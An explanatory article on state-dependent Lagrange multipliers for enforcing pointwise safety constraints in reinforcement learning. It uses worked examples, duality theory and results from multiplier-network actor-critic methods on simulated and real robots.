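# State-dependent Lagrange multipliers for pointwise constraints in reinforcement learning

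## Constrained reinforcement learning and what an average constraint allows

A Lagrange multiplier is a number that sets how heavily breaking a constraint counts against an optimiser's main objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act, practitioners usually attach one multiplier to a safety limit and adjust it during training. A single multiplier can control only one quantity, normally an average over situations. A state-dependent Lagrange multiplier replaces the number with a function, usually a neural network, that gives a separate penalty weight for each situation, with the aim of enforcing the limit in every situation rather than only on average.

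For some tasks, limiting the average number of violations is not enough, because a single violation ruins the task. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. If the robot releases the glass early even once, the task fails, even if the robot satisfies the constraint the rest of the time.

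### States, policies and value functions

The standard model of the learning task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent (the program that learns) observes a state $s$, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this might be its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a degree of braking, and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number scoring that step. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

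The value function of a policy is the total reward to expect from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return $J(\pi)$, which is the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the distribution $\rho$ of initial states.

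Most practical problems have too many states for a table of values, so neural networks stand in for both the policy and the value function. Actor-critic learning trains the two together. In the terms of the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. After each step the critic computes an error,

$$\delta = r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new state, minus the value predicted beforehand. The critic shifts $V(s)$ in the direction of $\delta$. The actor makes the chosen action more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this two-part design to a 1983 system by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole.

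### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher Routledge presents as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Costs have a value function of their own, the cost value function:

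$$V_c^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Its average over initial states is the expected cumulative cost $C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[V_c^\pi(s)]$, and the CMDP is the problem

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d.$$

To solve it, one folds the constraint into the objective with a scalar multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which gives the Lagrangian

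$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Suppose that, for each policy, an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to minimise $L$. The opponent can lower $L$ only to $J(\pi)$ if the policy meets the limit, but can drive $L$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ if the policy breaks it. Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

Reversing the order and fixing $\lambda$ first makes the problem easier in practice. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) show in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that finding the best policy then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the penalised reward $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$. The best attainable value, $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, is the dual function. It is never below the true constrained optimum, and the remaining task is to find the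 $\lambda$ that minimises it.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this smallest value equals the true optimum if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), even though the constrained problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a single policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which makes the two values equal. An optimal policy for a CMDP may have to be such an average, choosing at random between actions to land exactly on the limit.

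The slope of $g$ at $\lambda$ is $d-C(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy at that price. A step downhill on $g$ gives the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d),\,0\big\}$$

with step size $\eta$. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls when there is slack. The method goes by the name of dual ascent, because many authors minimise $-J$ instead of maximising $J$, and the same step then climbs the dual function. In practice an algorithm does not wait for the best policy at each price. It alternates small policy updates with small multiplier updates, and a second critic estimates the cost.

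The Lagrangian method is simple to add to existing algorithms but takes tuning. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, too large a starting value or step size for the multiplier $\lambda$ may lower the reward, while too small a one may let the agent break the constraint. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped return and cost against fixed values of $\lambda$ and found that the trade-off between them was highly sensitive to $\lambda$. Automatic updates matched and sometimes beat the best fixed value in their tests, although the multiplier oscillated during training.

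### Conditions at the optimum

Four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, describe the point at which the policy and the multiplier have both settled. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ they read:

- Stationarity: $\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\nabla_\theta C(\pi_\theta)=0$. No small change to the policy improves the penalised objective.
- Primal feasibility: $C(\pi_\theta)\le d$. The policy meets the limit.
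- Dual feasibility: $\lambda\ge 0$. The price is never a subsidy.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda\,(C(\pi_\theta)-d)=0$. The price can be positive only if the policy uses up the whole allowance.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive complementary slackness from the absence of a duality gap, and show that for convex problems any point satisfying all four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions is optimal. Optimizing a neural network policy is not a convex problem, so the conditions may hold at a point that is only locally optimal. The book also shows that, where the optimal value varies smoothly with the constraint limit, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens.

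### A two-state example

In a simple example, an agent starts in one of two equally likely states and chooses a single action $a$, such as a driving speed. The reward in both states is $-(a-1)^2/2$, so an agent that ignored costs would choose $a=1$. The cost is $0.25a$ in state 1 and $a$ in state 2, so any given speed is four times as dangerous in state 2. The mean cost may not exceed 0.5. Because the episode ends after one action, the cost value function in each state is the cost of the action taken there.

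At $a=1$ in both states the costs are 0.25 and 1, with a mean of 0.625, so the constraint forces a change. With actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ the Lagrangian is

$$L=\tfrac12\Big[-\tfrac{(a_1-1)^2}{2}-\tfrac{(a_2-1)^2}{2}\Big]-\lambda\Big[\tfrac12(0.25a_1+a_2)-0.5\Big].$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to the actions to zero gives $a_1=1-0.25\lambda$ and $a_2=1-\lambda$. The mean cost is then $0.625-0.53125\lambda$, which equals 0.5 when $\lambda=4/17\approx0.235$.

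| | Cost at $a=1$ | Action at $\lambda\approx0.235$ | Cost at that action | Cost minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 0.941 | 0.235 | −0.265 |
| State 2 | 1.00 | 0.765 | 0.765 | +0.265 |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.853 | 0.500 | 0 |

Dual ascent finds this solution. It starts from $\lambda=0$ with step size 1 and recomputes the best actions at each step, and the multiplier goes through 0.125, 0.184, 0.211 and 0.224 before converging to 0.235. All four KKT conditions hold there, which guarantees an optimum because the reward is concave and the cost is linear.

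The average constraint holds exactly, yet the cost in state 2 is about 50% above the limit. The cost in state 1 is 0.265 below the limit, which offsets the excess of 0.265 in state 2. Longer training would not remove this excess, because the correct solution to the problem as stated includes it.

A scalar multiplier responds to a hazard only in proportion to how often the hazard occurs, so the problem gets worse when the dangerous state is rarer. If state 2 came up in a third of episodes or fewer, the mean cost at $a=1$ would be within the limit. The multiplier would then be zero, and the agent would drive at full speed in state 2, at twice the permitted cost.

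The same offsetting can happen over time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may violate a constraint at particular steps while the cost of its whole trajectory stays below the threshold. Better optimisers do not help, because the constraint applies to the cumulative cost and not to the cost at each step. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (October 2026) still listed this in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* as a limitation of Lagrangian methods for CMDPs and of several other methods that bound expected cumulative cost.

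### The pointwise problem

The remedy is to impose the limit state by state. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(s)\le d\ \text{ for every } s\in\mathcal I,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is a set of initial states from which some policy can meet the limit (a car already too close to brake would not belong to it). This is a pointwise constraint; many papers say "statewise". In the example it caps the action in state 2 at 0.5, whatever happens in state 1.

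If every possible initial state belongs to $\mathcal I$, a policy that satisfies the pointwise constraint also satisfies the average one, because a mean of numbers no greater than $d$ is itself no greater than $d$. Ma and colleagues prove this, and the two-state solution shows that the converse is false. With all initial states feasible and the same $d$, the policies that satisfy the pointwise constraint are therefore a subset of those that satisfy the average one, so the optimal reward under the pointwise constraint may be lower but cannot be higher. Ma and colleagues also state a theorem, under convexity assumptions, that the pointwise optimum earns at least as much reward as the average one, but in this setting the inequality must be reversed.

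A limit on $V_c^\pi(s)$ still allows some averaging, because the cost value function adds up costs over time and averages over random outcomes. Zhao and colleagues define a stricter problem in which every transition must respect its own limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) also limits the mean cost of each decision and counts only the amounts above the limit, so a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. The formulations agree when the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and $d=0$, because $V_c^\pi(s)\le 0$ then holds only if the trajectory from $s$ has no chance of ever entering an unsafe state.

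A Lagrangian carries one multiplier for each constraint, and the pointwise problem has a constraint for each state. Weighted by the initial distribution, it becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,(V_c^\pi(s)-d)\big],$$

and complementary slackness now applies separately in each state: $\lambda(s)\,(V_c^\pi(s)-d)=0$. Where the policy has slack, the price must be zero. The two-state example shows why a single number cannot do this job. Bringing the cost in state 2 down to 0.5 takes a price of 0.5. Charged in state 1 as well, that price would cut the action there to 0.875, although state 1 was never in danger of reaching the limit.

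One could instead add up the violations over all states and attach a single multiplier to the total. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a uniform penalty tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions while leaving it unsafe in hazardous ones. The result depends on whether slack in one state can cancel excess in another. If it can, constraining the total is equivalent to constraining the average. If only excesses count, a large enough multiplier solves the two-state example. But the total can then never fall below zero, so no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, Slater's condition fails, and dual ascent can raise the multiplier but never lower it.

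With finitely many states, the multipliers form a vector with one entry per state. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) uses such a vector for a problem with a safety limit at every state. But speeds and distances vary continuously, and a continuous state space would need infinitely many entries, so the multiplier has to become a function $\lambda(s)$.

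## Multipliers as functions and measures in optimal control and constrained decision processes

In the two-state example, the multiplier function has two values, and the best actions are $a_1=1-0.25\,\lambda(1)$ and $a_2=1-\lambda(2)$. Full speed in state 1 is well within the limit of 0.5, so $\lambda(1)=0$ and $a_1$ stays at 1. In state 2, $\lambda(2)=0.5$ reduces the action to 0.5.

| | Scalar multiplier | State-dependent multiplier |
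|---|---|---|
| Price in state 1 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Price in state 2 | 0.235 | 0.5 |
| Action in state 1 | 0.941 | 1 |
| Action in state 2 | 0.765 | 0.5 |
| Cost in state 2 | 0.765 | 0.5 |
| Mean objective | −0.0147 | −0.0625 |

The agent now drives faster in the harmless state and slower in the dangerous one. The stricter guarantee lowers the mean objective by about 0.048.

Each $\lambda(s)$ is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the limit at $s$ tightens. If the limit in state 2 is $\ell$, the best reward available there is $-(1-\ell)^2/2$, and the slope of this expression at $\ell=0.5$ is 0.5. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.49 therefore loses about 0.005 of reward from state 2. The same change in state 1 loses nothing. A multiplier function thus shows where the safety limits reduce reward. These are not always the hazardous states, because a hazardous state has a multiplier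 of zero if the most rewarding action there already meets the limit with room to spare.

### From a list of prices to a measure

With $n$ constraints, small shifts $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ in their limits change the optimum by roughly $\sum_i\lambda_i\varepsilon_i$. If a constraint applies at every instant of an interval $[0,T]$, the shifts form a function $\varepsilon(t)$, and the multiplier must be a linear rule that turns any continuous $\varepsilon(t)$ into a number. *Analyzing a Maximum Principle for Finite Horizon State Constrained Problems* (2019) relies on the classical theorem that every bounded rule of this kind is an integral of $\varepsilon$ against a finite measure.

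A measure assigns a weight to each set of instants. If it spreads the weight smoothly, the multiplier is an ordinary function $\lambda(t)$ and the integral is $\int\lambda(t)\varepsilon(t)\,dt$. A measure can also concentrate weight at a single instant, as a point mass.

Point masses turn up in simple problems of optimal control, the theory of steering a system that moves continuously in time. Sethi (2021), in *The Maximum Principle*, a textbook chapter on limits that apply to the state itself, such as an inventory that must not go negative, opens with one. The state $x$ starts at 0 and grows at a rate $u$ that the controller picks between 0 and 3. The aim is to use as little total control $\int_0^3 u\,dt$ as possible while keeping

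$$x(t)\ \ge\ 1-(t-2)^2\quad\text{for all } t\in[0,3].$$

The required level is a parabola that crosses zero at $t=1$ and peaks at 1 when $t=2$. The textbook solution applies no control until $t=1$, then uses $u=2(2-t)$ to follow the parabola up to its peak, and applies none after that. The total control is 1.

The constraint is tight throughout the interval from 1 to 2, but the multiplier is a point mass of size 1 at $t=2$ and zero everywhere else, as the perturbation argument shows. Since $x$ can never decrease, the total control needed is the highest level required at any time. If the required level drops by $\varepsilon\,\delta(t)$, for a fixed continuous function $\delta$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the total control needed falls by approximately $\varepsilon\,\delta(2)$. Lowering the required level only near $t=1.5$ saves no control, because the state still has to reach 1 at $t=2$.

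The same point mass appears as a jump in the costate, the marginal value of the state at a given time. *The Maximum Principle* computes the costate directly from the value function. Before $t=2$, an extra unit of $x$ saves a unit of control later, so the costate is 1. After $t=2$ it saves nothing, so the costate is 0. The drop equals the weight of the point mass at $t=2$.

No bounded function reproduces this multiplier exactly. If $\lambda(t)$ never exceeds $M$, the weight it gives to an interval of width $w$ around $t=2$ is at most $Mw$, which shrinks to zero with $w$, while the point mass gives every such interval a weight of 1. Capping the multiplier also weakens the lower bound that the dual function places on the optimum of a minimisation problem. For a cap of $M\ge\tfrac12$, the best choice is a block of height $M$ and width $1/M$ centred on $t=2$, which gives the bound $1-1/(12M^2)$,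 or 0.917 for $M=1$ and 0.9992 for $M=10$. The bound approaches the true value of 1 as the cap rises but never reaches it. A neural network with continuous activation functions and fixed weights computes a continuous function, which is bounded on any closed and bounded set of inputs, so it too can only approximate a point mass with a tall, narrow spike.

Most of the theory of state constraints concerns where such masses may occur. In *Note on Pontryagin maximum principle with running state constraints and smooth dynamics* (2016), complementary slackness requires the integral of the constraint function against the multiplier measure to equal zero. Since the constraint function is never positive on an admissible path and the measure is never negative, all the measure's weight must lie where the constraint is tight. Rockafellar formulated a dual control problem that allows jumps in the costates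 by requiring only that they have bounded variation, and Hartl, Sethi and Vickson (1995) surveyed how the different versions of the optimality conditions are related.

The costate does not always jump, however. For constraints of the kind in the example, Sethi notes that it stays continuous if the path meets or leaves the boundary at an angle. The textbook path meets the parabola at an angle at $t=1$, with no jump, and leaves it smoothly at $t=2$, where the costate jumps. Frankowska's *Regularity of the Adjoint Variable in Optimal Control under State Constraints* identifies a class of constraints for which the costate has no jumps.

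### When a function of the state is enough

The two-state example extends easily to a continuum of states. Let the start state $s$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let action $a$ cost $s\,a$, so that the original states are $s=0.25$ and $s=1$. With a limit of 0.5 in every state, the best action is 1 up to $s=0.5$ and $0.5/s$ beyond it, and the multiplier is

$$\lambda(s)=\frac{1}{s}\Big(1-\frac{1}{2s}\Big)\ \text{ for } s>0.5,\qquad \lambda(s)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

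This function is continuous and never exceeds 0.5, so a small network can easily approximate it. The function is this simple because the agent chooses a separate action in each state.

If the states share a decision, the weight can concentrate at a single point here too. Suppose every start state $s$ leads to the same junction, where the agent arrives with an accumulated cost of $s/4$ and then picks one speed $a$ at a further cost of $a$. With a total limit of 0.75, the speed must satisfy $a\le 0.75-s/4$ for every $s$. Only the worst start state, $s=1$, restricts the choice, and the multiplier is a point mass of 0.5 at that state, which has probability zero under a uniform distribution.

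A policy network that shares parameters across states can couple them in the same way. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write the multiplier as a function, and their stationarity condition integrates $\lambda(x)$ over states. This form cannot represent point masses, and limiting $\lambda$ to what a particular network can represent may introduce a separate error.

### Prices on visits to a state

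An older route to state-dependent multipliers limits how often the system visits each state. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$m^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s)$$

be the discounted number of visits to $s$, known as the density of $s$. There are two ways to add up the return. One can weight the value of each start state by the chance of starting there, or weight the immediate reward in each state by the number of visits:

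$$J(\pi)=\sum_s\rho(s)\,V^\pi(s)=\sum_s m^\pi(s)\,r^\pi(s),$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the average immediate reward in $s$ under the policy. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, proved that optimising over values and optimising over densities are dual problems with no gap between them. For continuous systems their theorem assumes that unique, differentiable solutions exist.

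The proof starts from a conservation law: visits to $s$ come either from starting there or from arriving from another state,

$$m(s)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s\mid s')\,m(s').$$

If we attach a multiplier $V(s)$ to this equation and collect the terms that contain $m(s)$, the coefficient of $m(s)$ is $r^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)V(s')-V(s)$. At the optimum, this coefficient is zero at every state the policy visits, which is the equation that defines the value function. The value of a state is therefore a multiplier that measures how much one more visit to that state would add to the return.

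If we also impose a limit $m(s)\le m_{\max}(s)$ at each state, each limit has its own multiplier $\sigma(s)\ge 0$. The coefficient of $m(s)$ gains the term $-\sigma(s)$, which has the same effect as lowering the reward in $s$ by $\sigma(s)$. Chen and Ames use this to keep a system out of a danger region. They solve the control problem with $\sigma$ as an added running cost inside the region, compute the resulting density, raise $\sigma$ wherever the density exceeds its limit, and repeat. They applied the method to simulated robot navigation and traffic control, and to a physical Segway.

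If the tolerance is zero, $\sigma$ can rise but never fall, like a single multiplier on the total excess. In a finite problem where the agent can avoid the region altogether, this does no harm at the exact optimum, because once $\sigma$ is high enough to keep the agent out, raising it further doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents that have no model of their environment. Their algorithm collects experience, replaces each recorded reward $r$ with $r+\sigma_-(s)-\sigma_+(s)$, where $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$ are the multipliers for the lower and upper limits on visits, and passes the result to a standard reinforcement learning method. It then estimates the density from fresh experience and updates both multipliers by dual ascent. They proved that the algorithm converges to a near-optimal solution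 with a bounded error even if each policy update is imperfect. In one of their examples, electric vehicles crossing Manhattan must keep their batteries above a threshold without exceeding a cap on vehicle density at each charging station.

### Visits to a state and value from a state

A density limit at $s$ restricts how trajectories arrive at $s$, whereas a pointwise limit on the cost value function restricts what happens after a start at $s$. In the two-state example, the agent starts in state 2 half the time regardless of its policy, so no limit on visits to state 2 could slow it down there. The limit on $V_c^\pi(2)$ does so directly.

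The two kinds of limit also average over different things. Let $N^\pi(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by trajectories that start at $s$. Then

$$m^\pi(s')=\sum_s\rho(s)\,N^\pi(s,s'),\qquad V_c^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}N^\pi(s,s')\,c(s'),$$

if the cost depends only on the state. The density keeps the visited states apart but averages over starts. The cost value function keeps the starts apart but adds up costs wherever they occur. Suppose an agent starts at A or B with equal probability and makes 0 visits to a hazard from A and 0.2 from B. The density of the hazard is 0.1, so a density limit of 0.1 holds. If each visit costs 1, the cost value from B is 0.2, twice a pointwise limit of 0.1. The distinction disappears at a limit of zero, since an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero.

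Qin and colleagues point out that the expected cost in a CMDP is a weighted sum of densities, so the usual averaged constraint is a special case of their density constraint. An averaged value constraint can limit visits to one chosen state, but limiting visits to every state requires a separate cost function and value function for each, and therefore infinitely many if the states are continuous. They compare density constraints only with averaged constraints, and limiting the value from each start state is a different problem.

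The multiplier $\sigma(s)$ applies whenever the agent is in $s$, however it got there, so the penalised problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process. The multiplier $\lambda(s_0)$ of a value constraint instead applies to every cost on a trajectory that starts at $s_0$, which gives the penalised reward $r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda(s_0)\,c(s_t,a_t)$. Two trajectories that pass through the same state can therefore have different multipliers, which makes duality harder.

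### Why zero duality gap does not carry over

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers any finite number of constraints, provided that all of them average over the same distribution of start states. That condition matters because their proof mixes the occupation measures of two policies to obtain a third. The third policy's action probabilities at a state depend on how often each original policy visits that state, which depends on where the trajectories start. If each start state has its own constraint, a single policy would have to match the average of the two original costs from every start state at once, and in general no policy does.

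A small example shows that the gap can be real. An agent starts at junction X or junction Y with equal probability. At X it can stop, or go on to Y at a cost of 1. At Y it can stop, or go on at a cost of 1 and earn a reward of 1. There is no discounting, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5 from either start. If the agent goes on with probability $p$ at X and $q$ at Y, then

$$V_c(X)=p(1+q),\qquad V_c(Y)=q,\qquad J=\tfrac12(pq+q).$$

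The best policy has $q=1/2$ and $p=1/3$, with a return of 0.333. Always stopping incurs zero cost, so Slater's condition holds. Yet the dual function's minimum is 0.375, at $\lambda(X)=0.5$ and $\lambda(Y)=1$, where the Lagrangian simplifies to $0.375-0.25\,p(1-q)$.

An agent could earn an average return of 0.375 within both limits by drawing a plan at random at the start of each episode and sticking to it throughout. The plan would be to go on at both junctions with probability 1/4, only at Y with probability 1/4, and at neither with probability 1/2. Converting this mixture into a policy that chooses afresh at each junction, as in the proof, gives $p=0.25$ and $q=0.6$. The average return and average cost are still 0.375 and 0.5, so the policy meets the averaged constraint. But the cost is now 0.4 from X and 0.6 from Y, which breaks the pointwise limit at Y.

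The gap affects which policies a dual method finds. At the optimal multipliers, the policies that maximise the Lagrangian are those with $p=0$ or $q=1$. Of these, the best that satisfies both constraints is $p=0$, $q=1/2$, with a return of only 0.25. The true optimum satisfies the KKT conditions with multipliers of about 0.33 and 1.22, but it is a saddle point of the Lagrangian in $p$ and $q$, so an agent that maximises the Lagrangian at those multipliers moves away from it.

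The gap closes if the agent remembers where it started. At Y, it can then always continue if it started at X and continue half the time if it started at Y. With $p=0.25$, this policy's return is 0.375 and its cost is exactly 0.5 from each start. With finitely many start states, letting the policy depend on the start splits the problem into a separate CMDP for each one, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies to every CMDP that meets Slater's condition. Density limits in a finite problem do not need this memory, because they are linear in the occupation measure under one start distribution.

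A similar failure occurs when one policy must work in several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) derives a nonzero duality gap for a problem with uncertain transition probabilities. The gap vanishes when the lower and upper bounds on the uncertain probability are equal.

A problem can have a large number of constraints and still have no duality gap. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, proved strong duality for a class of one-shot decision problems whose risk constraints each amount to uncountably many ordinary ones. One version of their result requires that the policy can choose its response to each observation independently, and that no single random outcome has positive probability, so that assigning different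 actions to different outcomes can replace randomizing between actions. Sequential problems lack this independence whenever trajectories from different starting states meet. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality for their pointwise problem, and report that their multipliers remained informative in complex environments where the assumption may fail.

### Weighting by the state distribution

The plain Lagrangian of the pointwise problem adds up $\lambda(s)(V_c^\pi(s)-d)$ over all feasible start states. In a continuous space a learning algorithm cannot compute that sum, so Ma and colleagues replace it with an average over the start distribution, which random samples can estimate. They justify the change by rewriting each constraint as

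$$\rho(s)\,\big(V_c^\pi(s)-d\big)\le 0.$$

Where $\rho(s)>0$, this is the same constraint in different units, so the multiplier in the plain sum is $\tilde\lambda(s)=\rho(s)\lambda(s)$. The plain multiplier measures the effect of a tighter limit on the overall return, and the weighted one measures its effect on the reward from $s$ alone.

Changing the probability of state 2 in the two-state example shows the effect:

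| Probability of state 2 | Scalar multiplier | Plain pointwise multiplier | Weighted pointwise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any value |

The weighted multiplier $\lambda(s)$ stays at 0.5 however rare the state becomes, as long as the state still occurs. Learning it takes longer for rarer states, because its average gradient is $\rho(s)(V_c^\pi(s)-d)$. If a state appears in one sample out of a hundred, its multiplier is updated only once in a hundred samples.

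For a start state with probability zero, the rewritten constraint becomes $0\le 0$, which any policy satisfies and any multiplier is consistent with. In a continuous space every individual state may have probability zero, so the weighted problem can enforce the limit only for almost every start state, meaning all except a set of total probability zero. If $V_c^\pi$ is continuous, the limit holds everywhere in the region that the start distribution covers (its support), because a violation at one state would extend to its neighbours. The weighted problem does not constrain starts outside the support, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly impose their constraint only on the support.

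The start distribution therefore determines where the agent has to be safe. If costs are 0 or 1 and the limit is zero, the constraint protects every state the agent may reach from a start state. This does not hold for a positive limit. For example, a start state may lead with probability 0.1 to a state with a cost value of 3. Ignoring discounting, that branch adds only 0.3 to the start state's cost value, so the start state can meet a limit of 0.5 even though the later state's cost value is six times the limit.

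## Actor-critic algorithms with a multiplier network

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind trained a multiplier network in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). The network takes a state and outputs the Lagrange multiplier for it. Ma and colleagues published the better-known feasible actor-critic (FAC) two years later. Both methods extend an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. Critics estimate future reward and future cost, the multiplier network sets the weight of cost relative to reward in each state, and the actor uses that weight to improve the policy.

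### A reward floor in every visited state

The DeepMind work began with a problem of wear and tear. A robot that learns to maximise task reward alone often switches its motors between their extremes many times a second, which wastes energy and strains the hardware. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward, but the right size of penalty is hard to find. Bohez and colleagues instead minimise effort subject to a floor on task performance, so reward and cost swap the places they have in a standard CMDP. Their pointwise problem is

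$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c^\pi(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\ge\bar V\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ visits.}$$

Here $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the same for cost. Averaging either one over the policy's actions gives the corresponding value function. To require a reward of $\bar r$ per step, one sets $\bar V=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of receiving $\bar r$ forever.

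The Lagrangian in state $s$ is $\lambda(s)\,(Q_r-\bar V)-Q_c$, where the multiplier weights the reward. If the value of a state is below the floor $\bar V$, $\lambda(s)$ rises and the effort cost $Q_c$ counts for relatively less there. Reversing the sign of the reward turns the floor into a ceiling on a cost, and Bohez and colleagues note that their derivation also applies to limits on cost.

The floor applies to a discounted sum, so it is looser than a limit on each step. In the quadruped experiments, the reward is forward speed, the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy acts 100 times a second. The constraint therefore applies to a weighted average of speed over roughly the next second, and the robot can slow down briefly if it soon makes up for it.

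A single network serves as critic and multiplier. Its shared layers feed separate outputs for $Q_r$, $Q_c$ and $\lambda$, on the assumption that nearby states have similar multipliers, just as they have similar values. Training draws batches from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The two value outputs minimise their prediction errors, and the multiplier output minimises

$$\max\{0,\lambda(s)\}\,\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V\big).$$

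This loss decreases when $\lambda(s)$ rises in states where the value is below the floor, or falls in states where the value is above it. The algorithm holds $Q_r$ fixed in this step because otherwise the network could reduce the loss by predicting less reward than the robot will receive. A coefficient weights the multiplier's loss relative to the prediction errors, and it had to range from 1 for the simplest simulated tasks to 0.0001 for a real robot arm.

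At the start of training the robot cannot yet do the task, so $\lambda$ may grow very large. To keep the actor's objective on a stable scale, Bohez and colleagues divide it by $\lambda+1$:

$$\frac{\lambda\,(Q_r-\bar V)-Q_c}{\lambda+1}.$$

The weights on reward and cost now add up to 1. With $\lambda=4$, for example, the weight on reward is 0.8 and the weight on cost is 0.2. Within one state, the division does not change which action is best.

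### Results on a simulated quadruped and a real arm

The main test used a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough terrain that it could not see. The cost was motor power plus a penalty whenever the legs hit the body. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained agents with fixed penalty weights and capped their reward at the target speed, so that going faster earned no extra reward.

| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight: error (m/s) | Fixed weight: penalty (W) | Learned multiplier: error (m/s) | Learned multiplier: penalty (W) |
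|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | +0.01 | 127 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 | 155 | +0.04 | 90 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 251 | +0.05 | 143 |

Of the fixed weights, the table shows 0.001, which came closest to the target speed at these three settings, though at 0.5 m/s it tied with a smaller weight that led to higher power use. With the learned multiplier, the robot used much less power at the two higher speeds. With the fixed weight, it used less power at 0.1 m/s but fell slightly short of the target speed. Without the cap on reward, the agents either stood still or ran at about 1.25 m/s and incurred penalties of at least 775 W.

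These figures show the benefit of adjusting the weight during training, which a scalar multiplier also does. Only one experiment isolates the effect of state dependence. Bohez and colleagues trained one agent with a single multiplier and another with $\lambda(s)$, both for a target of 0.5 m/s. The agent with the single multiplier repeatedly alternated between moving too slowly at low power and too fast at high power before it settled. The agent with $\lambda(s)$ stayed closer to the target throughout and ended with slightly lower penalties. This is evidence that state dependence makes learning smoother, but only at one target speed. The published tables average over steps, so they do not show how often the robot fell below the minimum speed, which a pointwise constraint should control.

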